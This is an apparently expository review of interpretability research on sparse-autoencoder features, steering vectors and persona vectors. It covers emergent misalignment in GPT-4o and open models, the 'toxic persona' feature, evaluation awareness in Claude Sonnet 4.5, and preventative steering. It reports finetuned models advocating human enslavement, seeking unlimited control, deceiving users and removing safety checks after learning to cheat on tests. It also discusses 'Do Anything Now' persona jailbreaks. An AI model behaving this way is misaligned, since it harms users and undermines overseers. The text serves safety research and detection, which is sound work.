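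Prompting remained well ahead in both replies, so AxBench's main conclusion still holds. However, its low score for SAE features does not hold up, at least for features that researchers have selected carefully. It is still unclear whether such features beat difference-in-means vectors, because neither reply tested those vectors on the same selected concepts. Jørgensen and Hansen's procedure also needs labelled texts, which are enough to compute a difference-in-means vector without a dictionary.

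### When a label does not match the effect

Both replies assume that a feature has one effect and that the hard part is finding it. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) question this in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*. They varied the steering strength, steered with several features at once, and compared the results with those from random directions that disturbed the activations by the same amount. Researchers usually check a label by steering with one feature at one typical strength.

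One feature in the smaller Gemma 2 model was labelled as relating to AI disclaimers because it was most active on phrases like "as an AI, I don't have feelings". Without steering, 97.2 per cent of the model's answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. The researchers then subtracted the feature's direction at about a quarter of the average length of the model's activations. The share of answers with disclaimers fell to 61.1 per cent, as the label would suggest. But the model's use of "we" for itself also rose, from 5.6 per cent of answers to all of them, although nothing in the texts that activated the feature had suggested this effect. The text was about as varied and coherent as before, so the change was not simply a breakdown.

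A similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B gave a less clear result. Amplifying it should have produced more disclaimers, but the disclaimer rate fell from 87.5 to 34.4 per cent, and the model wrote like a contemplative philosopher. Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 met the researchers' standard for intact text. A search through the 50 features most associated with Qwen's introspective answers found no other coherent switch. Such switches may be rare, or the model's output may become incoherent before most of them can appear.

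Steering with several features together produced an effect that no single feature produced. The researchers chose three Qwen features, labelled for philosophy of mind, AI disclaimers and wonder. When they suppressed any one of them, the model could still write a recipe for tomato soup. When they suppressed all three, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes in place of ingredients. This happened in 7 of 72 answers across six prompts, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that disturbed the activations equally. Five other sets of three features produced no such answers in 360 attempts, though they damaged the text in other ways. Seven cases are not many, but they suggest that the features affect ordinary writing in ways their labels don't describe.

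Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also found that the usual automatic checks for coherence in steered text can miss repeated phrases. These checks look for very short answers and for words or characters repeated many times in a row. In some conditions they detected no broken text, even though the model was repeating whole phrases so often that the variety of words had fallen to about a third of normal. A study that relies on these checks could count a partial breakdown as successful steering.

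Labels can also mislead when a feature predicts a behaviour without causing it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (October 2026), Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues looked for features that predict wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in two small Gemma 3 models. They used eight sets of questions and varied the prompt wording and answer order, which let them discard features that mainly tracked things like the letter of the correct option. They then measured how the remaining features affected the margin between the correct answer's logit and the highest logit among the wrong answers.

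Changing the selected features moved this margin more than changing random active features did, and corrected more answers. But answers rarely flipped, and the direction of a feature's effect was not stable when the researchers changed the format or the order of the options. Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the features reflect competition between answers in a particular context. For example, a feature that is active whenever the model is unsure would predict mistakes well, but removing it would not supply the right answer.

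The researchers also adapted an earlier method for finding features linked to false answers. It moved the margins more at the last token of the prompt, but did not significantly improve the rate of corrections, and 95.5 per cent of the features it used failed the check for format and content. A large effect on the output is therefore also not enough to show that a feature represents the concept it is named after.

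### Predicting side effects

Researchers normally discover a feature's side effects by steering with it and checking what else changes, which is slow for a dictionary with thousands of features. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) asked whether quick measurements could identify the features likely to cause side effects before steering with them.

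The idea follows from the overlap between directions. Suppose a researcher adds αd to an activation, where d is the feature's direction and α the strength. For a small push, the change in some feature j in a later layer is roughly

Δuⱼ ≈ α (gⱼ · d)

where gⱼ describes how sensitive feature j is to each number in the activation. If d overlaps with the sensitive directions of many later features, steering will disturb them all. A feature whose direction has many close neighbours in the dictionary is therefore a plausible suspect, as is one that directly affects a wide range of output tokens.

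Duan steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured two side effects, stability and collateral. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the output scores across texts, where 1 means the changes always lie along the same line. Collateral is the number of later features that the steering disturbs, relative to the size of its effect on the output. Duan trained a simple statistical model to predict both from measurements taken without steering, used it to rank features not used in training, and compared those predicted to be clean with those predicted to be messy.

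| Model | Stability, clean and messy | Collateral, clean and messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-small | 0.610 and 0.538 | 3.49 and 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 and 0.803 | 0.68 and 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 and 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 and 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 and 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 and 0.281 |

The ranking was of some use in every model, but it improved both measures only in GPT-2-small. The best single predictor also varied. Crowding among feature directions worked best in GPT-2-small, while the breadth of a feature's direct effect on the output was best for predicting collateral in Llama. A rule learned on one model may therefore not hold for another. In the two larger models, even the supposedly clean features had low stability, so their effect on the output depended heavily on the text.

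These tests used a small push at a single token, and Duan counted disturbed features without judging the text the model wrote. Steering experiments like the ones on Claude use much stronger pushes at many tokens, where the approximation above may fail. In GPT-2-small, the advantage in collateral effects had already weakened when Duan doubled the strength. Screening might save time by removing poor candidates, but the rest still need testing.

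### Evaluation awareness and DeepMind's change of strategy

On AxBench, instructing a model was the best way to make it mention something. But some questions about a model are hard to answer by instructing it. For example, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised the question of whether the model's good behaviour depended on recognising that it was being tested. Telling the model that the situation is real might only make it more suspicious.

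The auditors used simple contrastive vectors, computed as differences in means. With a vector for recognising a test, they could weaken that recognition inside the model and see whether it still behaved well. If the model behaves worse, and random vectors of the same size don't have the same effect, then its earlier good behaviour depended partly on recognising the test. The auditors could name this concept in advance, so they didn't need a dictionary to find it.

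Neel Nanda leads DeepMind's interpretability team and had also worked on the sparse probing study. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk published in December 2025, he pointed out that simple steering had worked better in this case than complex methods. On that basis, he argued that research should aim at measurable tasks tied to specific safety goals, without first requiring a complete understanding of a model.

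His team took the same position in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published the day before he spoke. Over the previous year, the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models. It now chose problems that it thought mattered directly for the safe development of artificial general intelligence, and measured progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for a goal that researchers cannot yet test directly. The post recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probing or reading the model's written reasoning, and using more complicated methods only when these fail. It also allows curiosity-driven research, but advises setting a time limit and then checking the findings on a proxy task.

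A commenter on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, objected that people usually can't predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful. Newton and Darwin could hardly have foreseen what their theories would change. This is a reasonable argument for having some researchers pursue basic understanding, but it gives less support to dictionaries in particular, because their supporters had also expected practical benefits, which the 2025 tests tried to find.

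The DeepMind researchers still saw some use for dictionaries. In the discussion of the March results, a member of the team said the most interesting applications were in discovery and generating hypotheses. A researcher can use a dictionary to find a concept that nobody was looking for, then test it with simpler tools.

In one small example from the probing study, the task was to tell human text from ChatGPT text. A feature that did this well (AUROC 0.82) was active mainly on full stops and other punctuation, which led the researchers to look at how the texts ended. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about style. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe would have led them to the same flaw in the data if they had looked at which tokens it responded to most.

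Marks attributed only about 35 per cent of interpretability's expected value to finding unanticipated problems. He thought controlling a known concept was more important when no labelled data can isolate it. In an earlier experiment, he and his colleagues worked with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies but relied partly on gender. They identified and removed the gender-related features without needing examples that separated gender from profession. Deleting gendered words from the text, a simpler method, was later found to work well too. Marks accepted that this made the task less impressive, but still expected interpretability to help where no such shortcut exists.

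SAEs also haven't been fully compared with simpler methods for discovery. Another participant in the discussion likened SAEs to clustering algorithms, which group data usefully without revealing its true structure. This person wrote that it was still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than methods that examine only a model's inputs and outputs and need no costly training beforehand.

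## The toxic persona feature behind emergent misalignment in GPT-4o

A puzzling result in February 2025 provided an opportunity to test whether dictionaries are useful for discovery. Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, and even argued for enslaving humans. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. Finetuning on secure code did not cause it, and *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that insecure code with an educational framing did not cause it either. The training examples were only code, so it was unclear what else the model had learned from them.

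That June, in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used a dictionary to look for an answer. They first tested whether the effect extended beyond code by having GPT-4o write wrong advice in eight other fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and finetuning a separate copy of the model on each set. Their misalignment score is the percentage of replies to 44 test prompts that a grader model judged to show malicious intent or to promote illegal or unethical acts. The original GPT-4o scored 0 and the insecure-code model 20. Models trained on wrong advice about maths, science, health or cars scored between 56 and 71, while training on correct advice had no such effect. When a user asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the model trained on wrong car-maintenance advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi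 scheme and counterfeiting.

A version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned when finetuned on the same data. Finetuning must therefore do more than weaken the model's safety training.

### Comparing a dictionary before and after finetuning

The researchers call their method model diffing. It has four steps:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of the GPT-4o base model, the text predictor that exists before post-training. This gave 2.1 million features. The researchers used the base model because they suspected that the relevant concepts formed during pretraining.
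2. Run the chat model on the 44 test prompts before and after the bad finetuning. For each feature i, compute Δᵢ = (average activation after) − (average activation before). Average this over nine misaligned models, rank the features and keep the 1,000 with the largest increases.
3. Steer the original model with each of the 1,000, at 0.4 times the typical length of an activation. Take the 40 that cause the most misalignment and find the highest strength for each at which no more than 10 per cent of replies are incoherent. Then subtract the same directions in the misaligned models, to see whether the bad behaviour goes away.
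4. Read the texts on which the surviving features are most active.

Ten features survived. Unlike the features in AxBench, each was on the list because of its effect, and its label came afterwards.

| Feature | Rank by increase in activation | Misalignment score when added to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | 10 | 57 |
| Sarcastic advice | 89 | 43 |
| Sarcasm and satire | 31 | 38 |
| Sarcasm in fiction | 55 | 23 |
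| "What not to do" | 340 | 15 |
| Conflict in fiction | 274 | 9 |
| Miscellaneous fiction | 401 | 8 |
| Understatement | 249 | 7 |
| Scathing review | 269 | 6 |
| First-person narrative | 573 | 6 |

The ranks in the middle column are a poor guide to the scores on the right. Nine features increased in activation more than the toxic persona feature did, but none of them made the final list. The researchers used the change in activation to shortlist candidates, then used steering to choose among them. The scores are probably slightly inflated, because the researchers picked the best of 1,000 candidates using the same prompts on which they report the results. This could matter for the features that scored 6 or 7, but it would hardly matter for the one that scored 57.

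### What the toxic persona feature responds to

In ordinary text, the feature is most active on quotations from people the context has shown to be morally dubious. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives three examples: a German fighter pilot in 1941 laughing about firing on a crowded market square, a schemer in a piece of Harry Potter fan fiction, and a character boasting of a foolproof system for seducing women. The feature seems to track who is speaking over a long stretch of text rather than particular words, since its activation often peaks on tokens other than the offensive ones.

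In conversations with the chat model, the feature activates most strongly on jailbreaks, especially those that tell the model to play a character without rules, such as "Do Anything Now". Wang's group tested this on 15,000 jailbreak prompts and 15,000 harmless ones. The feature's peak activation separated persona jailbreaks from harmless prompts with an AUROC of 0.96, and from other kinds of jailbreak with an AUROC of 0.93. The second figure is more informative because other jailbreaks also contain harmful requests but don't use a character. For instance, the user may claim to need the information for historical research.

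The feature raises the logits of words like "killing", "attackers" and "executions". Adding it made GPT-4o talk like an exaggerated villain. When offered one wish, the model asked for unlimited control over everyone's life. Wang and colleagues concluded that the feature represents a type of character more than any single trait, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature.

### Why bad advice would activate it

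The proposed explanation is that a model learns to imitate many kinds of people during pretraining, some of them malicious. Wrong advice is more likely to come from a malicious person than from a helpful assistant. Finetuning can therefore make the wrong answers more probable by strengthening the malicious persona, which also makes that persona's other behaviors more probable.

The researchers tested this without any finetuning. They added the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o's activations and measured the model's loss on each training set. The loss fell on every set of incorrect advice and rose on almost every set of correct advice. Finetuning on incorrect advice could therefore lower the loss by strengthening this one direction. The result doesn't show that finetuning did this first, since other changes would lower the loss too.

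A second piece of evidence came from o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model receives only a score for each answer, not examples of bad answers. When they rewarded wrong answers, o3-mini also became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT". A score contains very little information about how to be malicious, so the model presumably had the persona already.

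### Steering down, and the feature as a detector

OpenAI reports that subtracting the direction from the misaligned models reduced their bad behaviour, almost completely in the insecure-code model but less completely in the one trained on bad legal advice. It also warns that steering strongly enough to cause misalignment sometimes made replies incoherent or cut them off, and calls adding a single vector a "blunt instrument" compared with finetuning.

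Across all nine domains, the change in the toxic persona feature's activation perfectly separated models trained on incorrect answers from those trained on correct ones. For the strongest features, the average activation on a single prompt was enough to classify a model accurately. However, this was a fairly easy test, because the researchers had selected the features using many of the same models.

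Datasets that mixed good and bad answers were harder cases. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for subtly wrong health advice and at 75 per cent for insecure code. The toxic persona feature was already clearly higher at 5 per cent, when the misalignment score was still 0. It therefore took less bad data to raise the feature than to change the behaviour. But each measurement comes from a separate, fully trained model, so the comparison doesn't show that the feature would rise first within one training run. A model trained on 5 per cent bad data also passed the behavioural test, so an alarm there is an early warning if the aim is to find bad datasets, but a false alarm if the aim is to find bad models.

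GPT-4o models trained to cheat on coding tests gave a similar result. They scored 0 for misalignment, yet the feature was more active than in models trained not to cheat. Other tests found that the cheating models were more likely to deceive users and remove safety checks, so here the feature looks more like a real early warning. By contrast, GPT-4o finetuned on human-written data gave some malicious replies, but only as it became incoherent, and the feature was barely active. Wang's group thinks this is a separate phenomenon. If so, the feature's low activation was correct, but anyone relying on the feature alone would have missed those replies.

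### Re-alignment with a few good examples

Further finetuning easily reversed the misalignment. The researchers took a model trained on insecure code, which had a misalignment score of 17.7 per cent, and finetuned it on secure code. After about 120 examples, the score fell to 0.1 per cent, which came from one ambiguous reply. Finetuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to insecure code, worked almost as well and lowered the score to 0.5 per cent.

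Even when its main misalignment score was low, the model had not fully returned to its original behaviour. On a wider set of tests, some kinds of misbehaviour were still above normal after 180 training steps, about five times as many as it took to lower that score. The model retrained on health advice also wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code, and its toxic persona feature became less active but did not return to its original level. Training on good examples from an unrelated field seems to suppress the persona but leave some of the narrow habit of writing insecure code. Wang and colleagues caution that so little retraining may not correct other kinds of misalignment.

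### Did it take a dictionary?

Researchers can also control the behaviour without a dictionary. Wang's group describes work in which Soligo and colleagues computed a difference-in-means vector from the aligned and misaligned replies of a smaller model. Adding the vector made a normal model misaligned, and ablating it made several misaligned models behave better. This is unsurprising, since simple vectors had already done well against dictionaries on steering benchmarks.

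The dictionary did, however, break the change into parts that people could interpret. Someone trying to explain why insecure code leads to talk of enslavement might well have guessed "evil" and built a vector for it, as researchers soon did from written descriptions of traits. They would have been much less likely to guess "sarcasm". Yet six of the ten features relate to sarcasm or something similar, and in chat data the three most directly sarcastic ones activate on requests for a sarcastic assistant. This makes sense in hindsight, because satire is one of the few kinds of writing with long passages of deliberately terrible advice.

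However, it helped that the researchers already knew about the misbehaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and could compare two nearly identical models. To see how much the prompts mattered, they ranked the features again using only the finetuning data. The toxic persona feature came 58th and the three main sarcasm features were also in the top 100, but two of the ten features dropped out of the top 1,000. Picking the important features from such a list would still require steering, which requires knowing what behaviour to look for.

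### One feature or several

The paper's data are evidence against emergent misalignment having a single cause. Wang's group tested the models for a dozen kinds of misbehaviour, and no finetuned model showed the same pattern of misbehaviour as GPT-4o steered with any one feature. For example, the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend illegal acts but did not make it get more facts wrong, whereas the sarcasm and satire feature did.

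OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined the features whose activation fell most after bad finetuning. The feature that fell furthest responds to explanatory and instructional writing and to the marker that opens the assistant's reply. Restoring it reduced misalignment to below 1 per cent in every misaligned model, with incoherence also below 1 per cent. But for many of the features that restored good behaviour, subtracting them from the original model caused little bad behaviour. Losing the assistant persona therefore seems to allow another persona to emerge without determining which one.

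The other follow-up questions the shortlist itself. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, point out that the features that change most need not be the ones that cause the behaviour. They instead estimate how much each feature contributed to a given reply:

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a the activation, ā the average activation over many prompts, and g the gradient of the loss on that reply with respect to the activation. Suppose the loss falls by 0.2 for each unit along d, and the projection on d is 3 when its average is 1. Then δ = 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so returning the projection to its average would raise the loss by roughly 0.4 and make the reply less likely. Subtracting the same quantity for a harmless reply to the same prompt leaves the feature's contribution to the misbehaviour.

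This method used 35 pairs of replies from a model trained on bad health advice, and found more features that could steer misalignment than ranking by activation did. The strongest was a new feature, labelled "provocative", which is active on heated political commentary. Adding it to an aligned model raised misalignment by 53 per cent. It was also the strongest feature for a different fault, agreeing with users' beliefs when the model shouldn't. The toxic persona feature may therefore be prominent partly because of how the first study searched for features.

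### Tests on open models in 2026

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated the analysis on four open models with public dictionaries in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (August 2026). They finetuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and compared it with a copy trained on good advice in the same field, so that changes due to the subject alone would cancel out. They used feature labels to select 25 to 39 of the features that rose or fell most in each model, then steered with them, allowing at most 10 per cent incoherent replies.

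| Model | Misaligned replies after bad finetuning | Misaligned replies with the best single feature | Features that caused misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 25–35% | 62% | 9 of 29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 17–28% | 35% | 7 of 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23–27% | 25% | 4 of 33 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 21–27% | 16% | 5 of 25 |

The best Gemma 3 feature closely resembles GPT-4o's toxic persona and is active on attempts to jailbreak an assistant into an "evil" or "uncensored" mode. Gemma 2 had no single equivalent. Its three strongest features each produced a different character, one demanding worship from the whole world, one laying down rules for how men and women should behave, and one rallying the masses. As in OpenAI's follow-up, the size of a feature's change did not predict its effect. The features that best caused misalignment did not always reverse it, and in Gemma 2 and Qwen they failed to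 do so across all three fields.

Because Vetter and colleagues chose features whose labels resembled those in earlier work, they were likely to find personas if any existed, but they also compared the selected features with 50 random ones per model from the same shortlist. In the three smaller models, the random features produced misaligned replies at most 0.2 per cent of the time on average, against 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected features. The labels were evidently informative, although four out of five selected features had no effect.

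The study also tested whether these personas come from pretraining text. Vetter's group searched a million web documents for those that most activated the harmful features, and found villains, abusers and a lot of sarcasm. Finetuning on cleaned-up versions of these documents mostly made the models incoherent. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote new questions and answers inspired by the same documents, and after training on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned replies up to 10.4 per cent of the time, compared with 4.0 per cent for questions and answers inspired by random documents. The content clearly contributes, but it is still unknown why it has this effect only after a model has rewritten it. The cause might be the question-and-answer format or something in the way models write.

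## Persona vectors for evil, sycophancy and hallucination

OpenAI's researchers found the toxic persona by searching through 2.1 million features. In July 2025, a month after their study, Runjin Chen and colleagues published *Persona Vectors*. In their method, a person names a trait and software finds a direction for it. The work came from Anthropic's fellows programme and used two open models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. It focused on evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making up facts). Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025), a summary for general readers, also mentions experiments on politeness, apathy, humour and optimism.

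### From a description to a vector

The pipeline's only inputs are a trait's name and a short description. *Toward Steering LLM Personality*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the next steps. Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes pairs of opposing system prompts, such as "You are an evil AI" and "You are a helpful AI". System prompts are standing instructions that a model receives before a conversation. Claude also writes 40 questions that leave room for the trait without mentioning it, such as questions about how to treat animals. The model under study answers each question ten times under each prompt. Five pairs of prompts and 20 of the questions give 1,000 replies under each kind of prompt, and the other 20 questions are kept for testing the finished vector.

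Some replies don't follow their system prompt. For example, an assistant told to be evil may refuse, and counting that refusal as an evil reply would make the result less accurate. A judge model, GPT-4.1-mini, therefore scores each reply for the trait from 0 to 100, and the pipeline keeps only the replies that behave as instructed. It averages each remaining reply's activations over its tokens, then computes a difference-in-means vector for each layer. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the pipeline finally selects the layer where steering has the strongest effect. Later studies of Qwen2.5-7B that follow Chen's choices steer at layer 20 of 28 for evil and sycophancy.

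Turner's and Panickssery's groups had both used the same arithmetic in 2023. Chen's group automated the prompt writing, so trying another trait takes little work. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used the same pipeline to generate prompts for 240 traits. Chen and colleagues also applied the vectors to training, which earlier steering work had mostly not addressed.

"Persona Vectors" finds each vector without a dictionary, then uses one to break the vector into finer features that help describe it. This is possible because a persona vector and the columns of a residual-stream dictionary are directions in the same space.

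The vector this recipe produces might still partly represent vocabulary or tone, because a cruel answer about animals uses different words from a kind one. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, avoided this by having Qwen2.5-14B read the same reply after two system prompts, one describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and the other as cautious. The difference could therefore come only from the description of the speaker. Nadaf extracted four directions in each of four unrelated domains. On a scale where 1 means that two sets of directions span the same space, the sets overlapped by 0.513 on average, against 0.0008 for random directions. The part they shared had an overlap of only 0.182 with a similar set for writing style. This suggests that at least one persona contrast is mostly something other than style, although Nadaf did not test Chen's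 vectors.

### Steering a trait and predicting it

The researchers steered at every token the model generated. The textbook reports that with the evil vector at a coefficient of 0.5, the model gives slightly less ethical advice but remains helpful. At 1.5 it suggests manipulation and deception, and at 2.5 it produces extreme content with apparent enthusiasm.

These vectors work, but other methods work better. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) compared difference-in-means vectors with steering methods that imitate the effect of a prompt. It set the steering strength so that the coherence score was 80, then measured how strongly the traits appeared. On Llama-3.1-8B, the difference-in-means vectors scored 49.8 and the best new method scored 99.1. The gap was smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, at 74.8 against 87.2. AxBench had also found that simple vectors performed much worse than trained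 methods.

Chen's group also used the vectors to predict a trait before the model began its reply. They wrote system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, combined them with various questions, and projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto the persona vector. Replies showed more of the trait when the projection was higher. A developer could in principle use this to stop an evil reply before its first word. However, the test was fairly easy because some of the prompts openly asked for the trait. Slow drift over a long conversation, which Anthropic also hopes to catch, is harder to detect with the vector.

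### Finetuning and the data that shifts a model

Chen and colleagues next studied changes that outlast a conversation. They built finetuning datasets that induce bad traits, some openly and some indirectly, as in emergent misalignment. One dataset consists of wrong answers to school maths problems. Models trained on it became more evil, more sycophantic and more prone to hallucinate.

For each finetuned model, the researchers measured how far its activations had moved along a persona vector and how strongly it showed the trait. VentureBeat's *New persona vectors from Anthropic* quotes their finding that the shifts in behaviour "strongly correlate with activation changes along corresponding persona vectors". Steering against the vector after training reversed much of the change in behaviour, which suggests that movement along the vector helps cause it. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent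 Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) takes the same kind of measurement at every checkpoint of a training run, using directions extracted once from the original model.

It would be more useful still to know the effect of a dataset before training on it. For this the researchers used the projection difference, which Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, write as

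projection difference = v · [a(x, y) − a(x, y′)]

Here v is the persona vector, a is the activation, x is a prompt from the dataset, y is the dataset's reply and y′ is the reply the model would have written itself. Suppose one training reply has a projection of 3.2 on the sycophancy vector, and the model's own reply to that prompt has a projection of 3.0. The difference is only 0.2, so training on the dataset's reply should change the model little, even though the reply is flattering. A second training reply has a projection of 1.5, but the model's own reply has 0.2. This difference is 1.3, so the second reply carries a greater risk of making the model more sycophantic.

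Chen's group finetuned models on three sets of samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots: those with the highest projection difference, those with the lowest, and a random selection. Models trained on the high samples showed more of the trait than models trained on the random ones, and models trained on the low samples usually showed less. The pattern held even after a language model had removed the samples that openly showed the trait. Some of the remaining problem samples would have been hard for a person to spot. Requests for romantic or sexual roleplay scored high for sycophancy, and replies that answered a vague question without asking for clarification promoted hallucination.

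The method is slow for a large dataset because the model has to write its own reply to every prompt. *DataShield* (2026), which filters data that would weaken a model's refusals, saves this step by using the projection at the last token of the prompt in place of the model's reply. Kowal and colleagues timed several methods on 1,000 training examples:

| Method | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Projection of the training reply alone | 57 |
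| Projection difference | 142 |
| Influence functions | 1,161 |
| Concept Influence | 1,170 |

Influence functions use gradients to estimate how much each training example affects a chosen output. Kowal's group introduced Concept Influence, which instead estimates each example's effect on a direction, such as a persona vector or an SAE feature. They showed that replacing two large matrices in this estimate with the identity gives the projection difference, a rough approximation. They then mixed good and bad examples in equal parts, removed those that each method ranked as most harmful, and retrained Qwen2.5-7B. Concept Influence reduced evil most, but the projections, which take less compute, did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many cases. The projection difference therefore seems a sensible choice for a first pass over a large dataset.

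### Adding the unwanted trait during training

A developer may want to train on a dataset that is harmful but also useful. Chen and colleagues first tried subtracting the persona vector from the trained model's activations as it generated text. This suppressed the trait but also lowered scores on the knowledge test MMLU.

Their alternative, preventative steering, was to add the evil vector to the activations throughout finetuning and remove it afterwards. Anthropic compares this to a vaccine. Evil training data normally pushes the weights towards evil, because a more evil model predicts that data better. If the added vector already makes the model more evil, the weights don't need to change to do so. In their experiments, the finished model stayed largely free of the trait, with little or no loss on MMLU.

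MMLU tests what a model knew before finetuning, so it cannot show whether preventative steering also stops the model from learning what the finetuning is meant to teach. Chen and Andy Arditi examined this in *Follow up experiments on preventative steering*, published that September. They finetuned Qwen2.5-7B on 1,000 facts from after its training cutoff, each rephrased as 20 short conversations. Learning unfamiliar facts tends to make a model hallucinate more, perhaps because it can't tell new facts from invented ones. For each kind of steering, they then chose the strength that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20.

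| Condition | Accuracy on the new facts |
|---|---|
| Before finetuning | about 6% |
| Ordinary finetuning | 93% |
| Finetuning, with the vector subtracted afterwards | 37% |
| Finetuning with preventative steering | 79% |

Subtracting the vector afterwards also lowered MMLU substantially, whereas preventative steering left it almost unchanged. Preventative steering is the better method. Chen and Arditi call its side effects minor, but a drop from 93 to 79 per cent means the model loses about one new fact in seven.

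### Why it works

In *Shifting the Gradient*, Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) tested the vaccine explanation on the same Qwen model. After finetuning on intensely evil replies, the model scored 91.7 out of 100 for evil, compared with 33.3 with preventative steering at one layer. On moderately evil data, steering lowered the score from 34.3 to 1.3.

The direction of the added vector matters. A random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the evil in place, and a sycophancy vector left 95 per cent. This is evidence against the possibility that the model had merely learned to be evil when the added vector was present, since any distinctive vector should then have worked.

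Grant's group found that adding the evil vector can raise the model's loss on evil text at the strengths that protect the model. If the vector worked only by supplying what the model needs to fit the data, adding it should lower that loss. They also measured the gradient, which gives the direction in which training pushes the activations. Evil data pushed the activations further along the evil vector without steering, but in the opposite direction with steering.

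Overshooting would explain both results. Suppose the model fits the evil data best when its projection on the vector is 5, and the projection starts at 1. Ordinary finetuning raises it by 4. If the researchers add 4 themselves, the model has nothing left to learn along this direction. If they add 6, the projection becomes 7, and training lowers the model's own contribution by 2. When they remove the added vector, the projection is −1, which is lower than before training.

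The same reasoning fits another, otherwise surprising result. Chen and Arditi also applied preventative steering while training a model on its own replies, which would not be expected to change its behavior. Sycophancy and hallucination fell from their ordinary levels to about zero. Grant and colleagues similarly found that preventative steering removes evil a model has already acquired. When they continued training a very evil model on evil data, its final evil score was 61 points lower with steering than without. But the reversed push is only part of the mechanism, since the protection weakened but did not disappear when they deleted that component of the gradient.

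Too much preventative steering can also stop the model from learning harmless habits. Grant's group wrote all the evil training replies in capital letters, a harmless habit the model was supposed to learn. Without preventative steering, 99.4 per cent of its later output was in capitals. At the usual steering strength, the figure was 50.8 per cent. Stronger settings removed nearly all the evil but also blocked the capitals.

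### Side effects and rival methods

A steady MMLU score says nothing about safety. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, finetuned three models on data that induces hallucination or sycophancy, with preventative steering at strengths from 0 to 3. MMLU never varied by more than 2.1 percentage points as they raised the strength. Refusals changed much more. This table gives the results for hallucination, using the share of harmful requests in the HarmBench test that succeeded:

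| Model | Successful attacks, unsteered | Successful attacks, steered | Hallucination score, steered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.0% | 22.0% | 94.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% | 4.4% | 77.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% | 6.3% | 70.0 |

The hallucination vector changed refusals more than it changed hallucination. This side effect was welcome, and it may have largely undone damage from the finetuning, because the hallucination data had made the models much easier to attack. The sycophancy vector caused smaller and less reassuring changes. Successful attacks on Llama rose from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, and in another test Qwen2.5-14B complied with 59 per cent of the unsafe prompts, up from 42. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise.

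Preventative steering left hallucination high in Tang's experiments, although Chen and Arditi had used it to bring hallucination back to normal. The two groups used different training data, and Chen and Arditi steered at every layer while Tang's group steered at only one. Grant's group also steered at one layer and saw partial protection on its most evil data. How well preventative steering works evidently depends on such choices, so a developer can't assume that a published result will hold in a different setup.

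There are now several competing ways to train on flawed data. Inoculation prompting tells the model to behave badly during training and leaves the instruction out afterwards. At settings that weakened the capital letters by a similar amount, Grant's group found it about as protective as preventative steering, with an evil score of 31.6. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) proposed training a small set of extra weights to carry the bad trait, attaching them during the main finetuning and then discarding them. They tested all three approaches in nine setups that each paired a wanted trait with an unwanted one, such as answering in French and emergent misalignment. On average, the extra weights were best at keeping the wanted trait while suppressing the other, but the uncertainty was too large to say by how much. Preventative steering did better than prompting when the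 model couldn't or wouldn't show the bad trait on request, and worked in two of three such cases.

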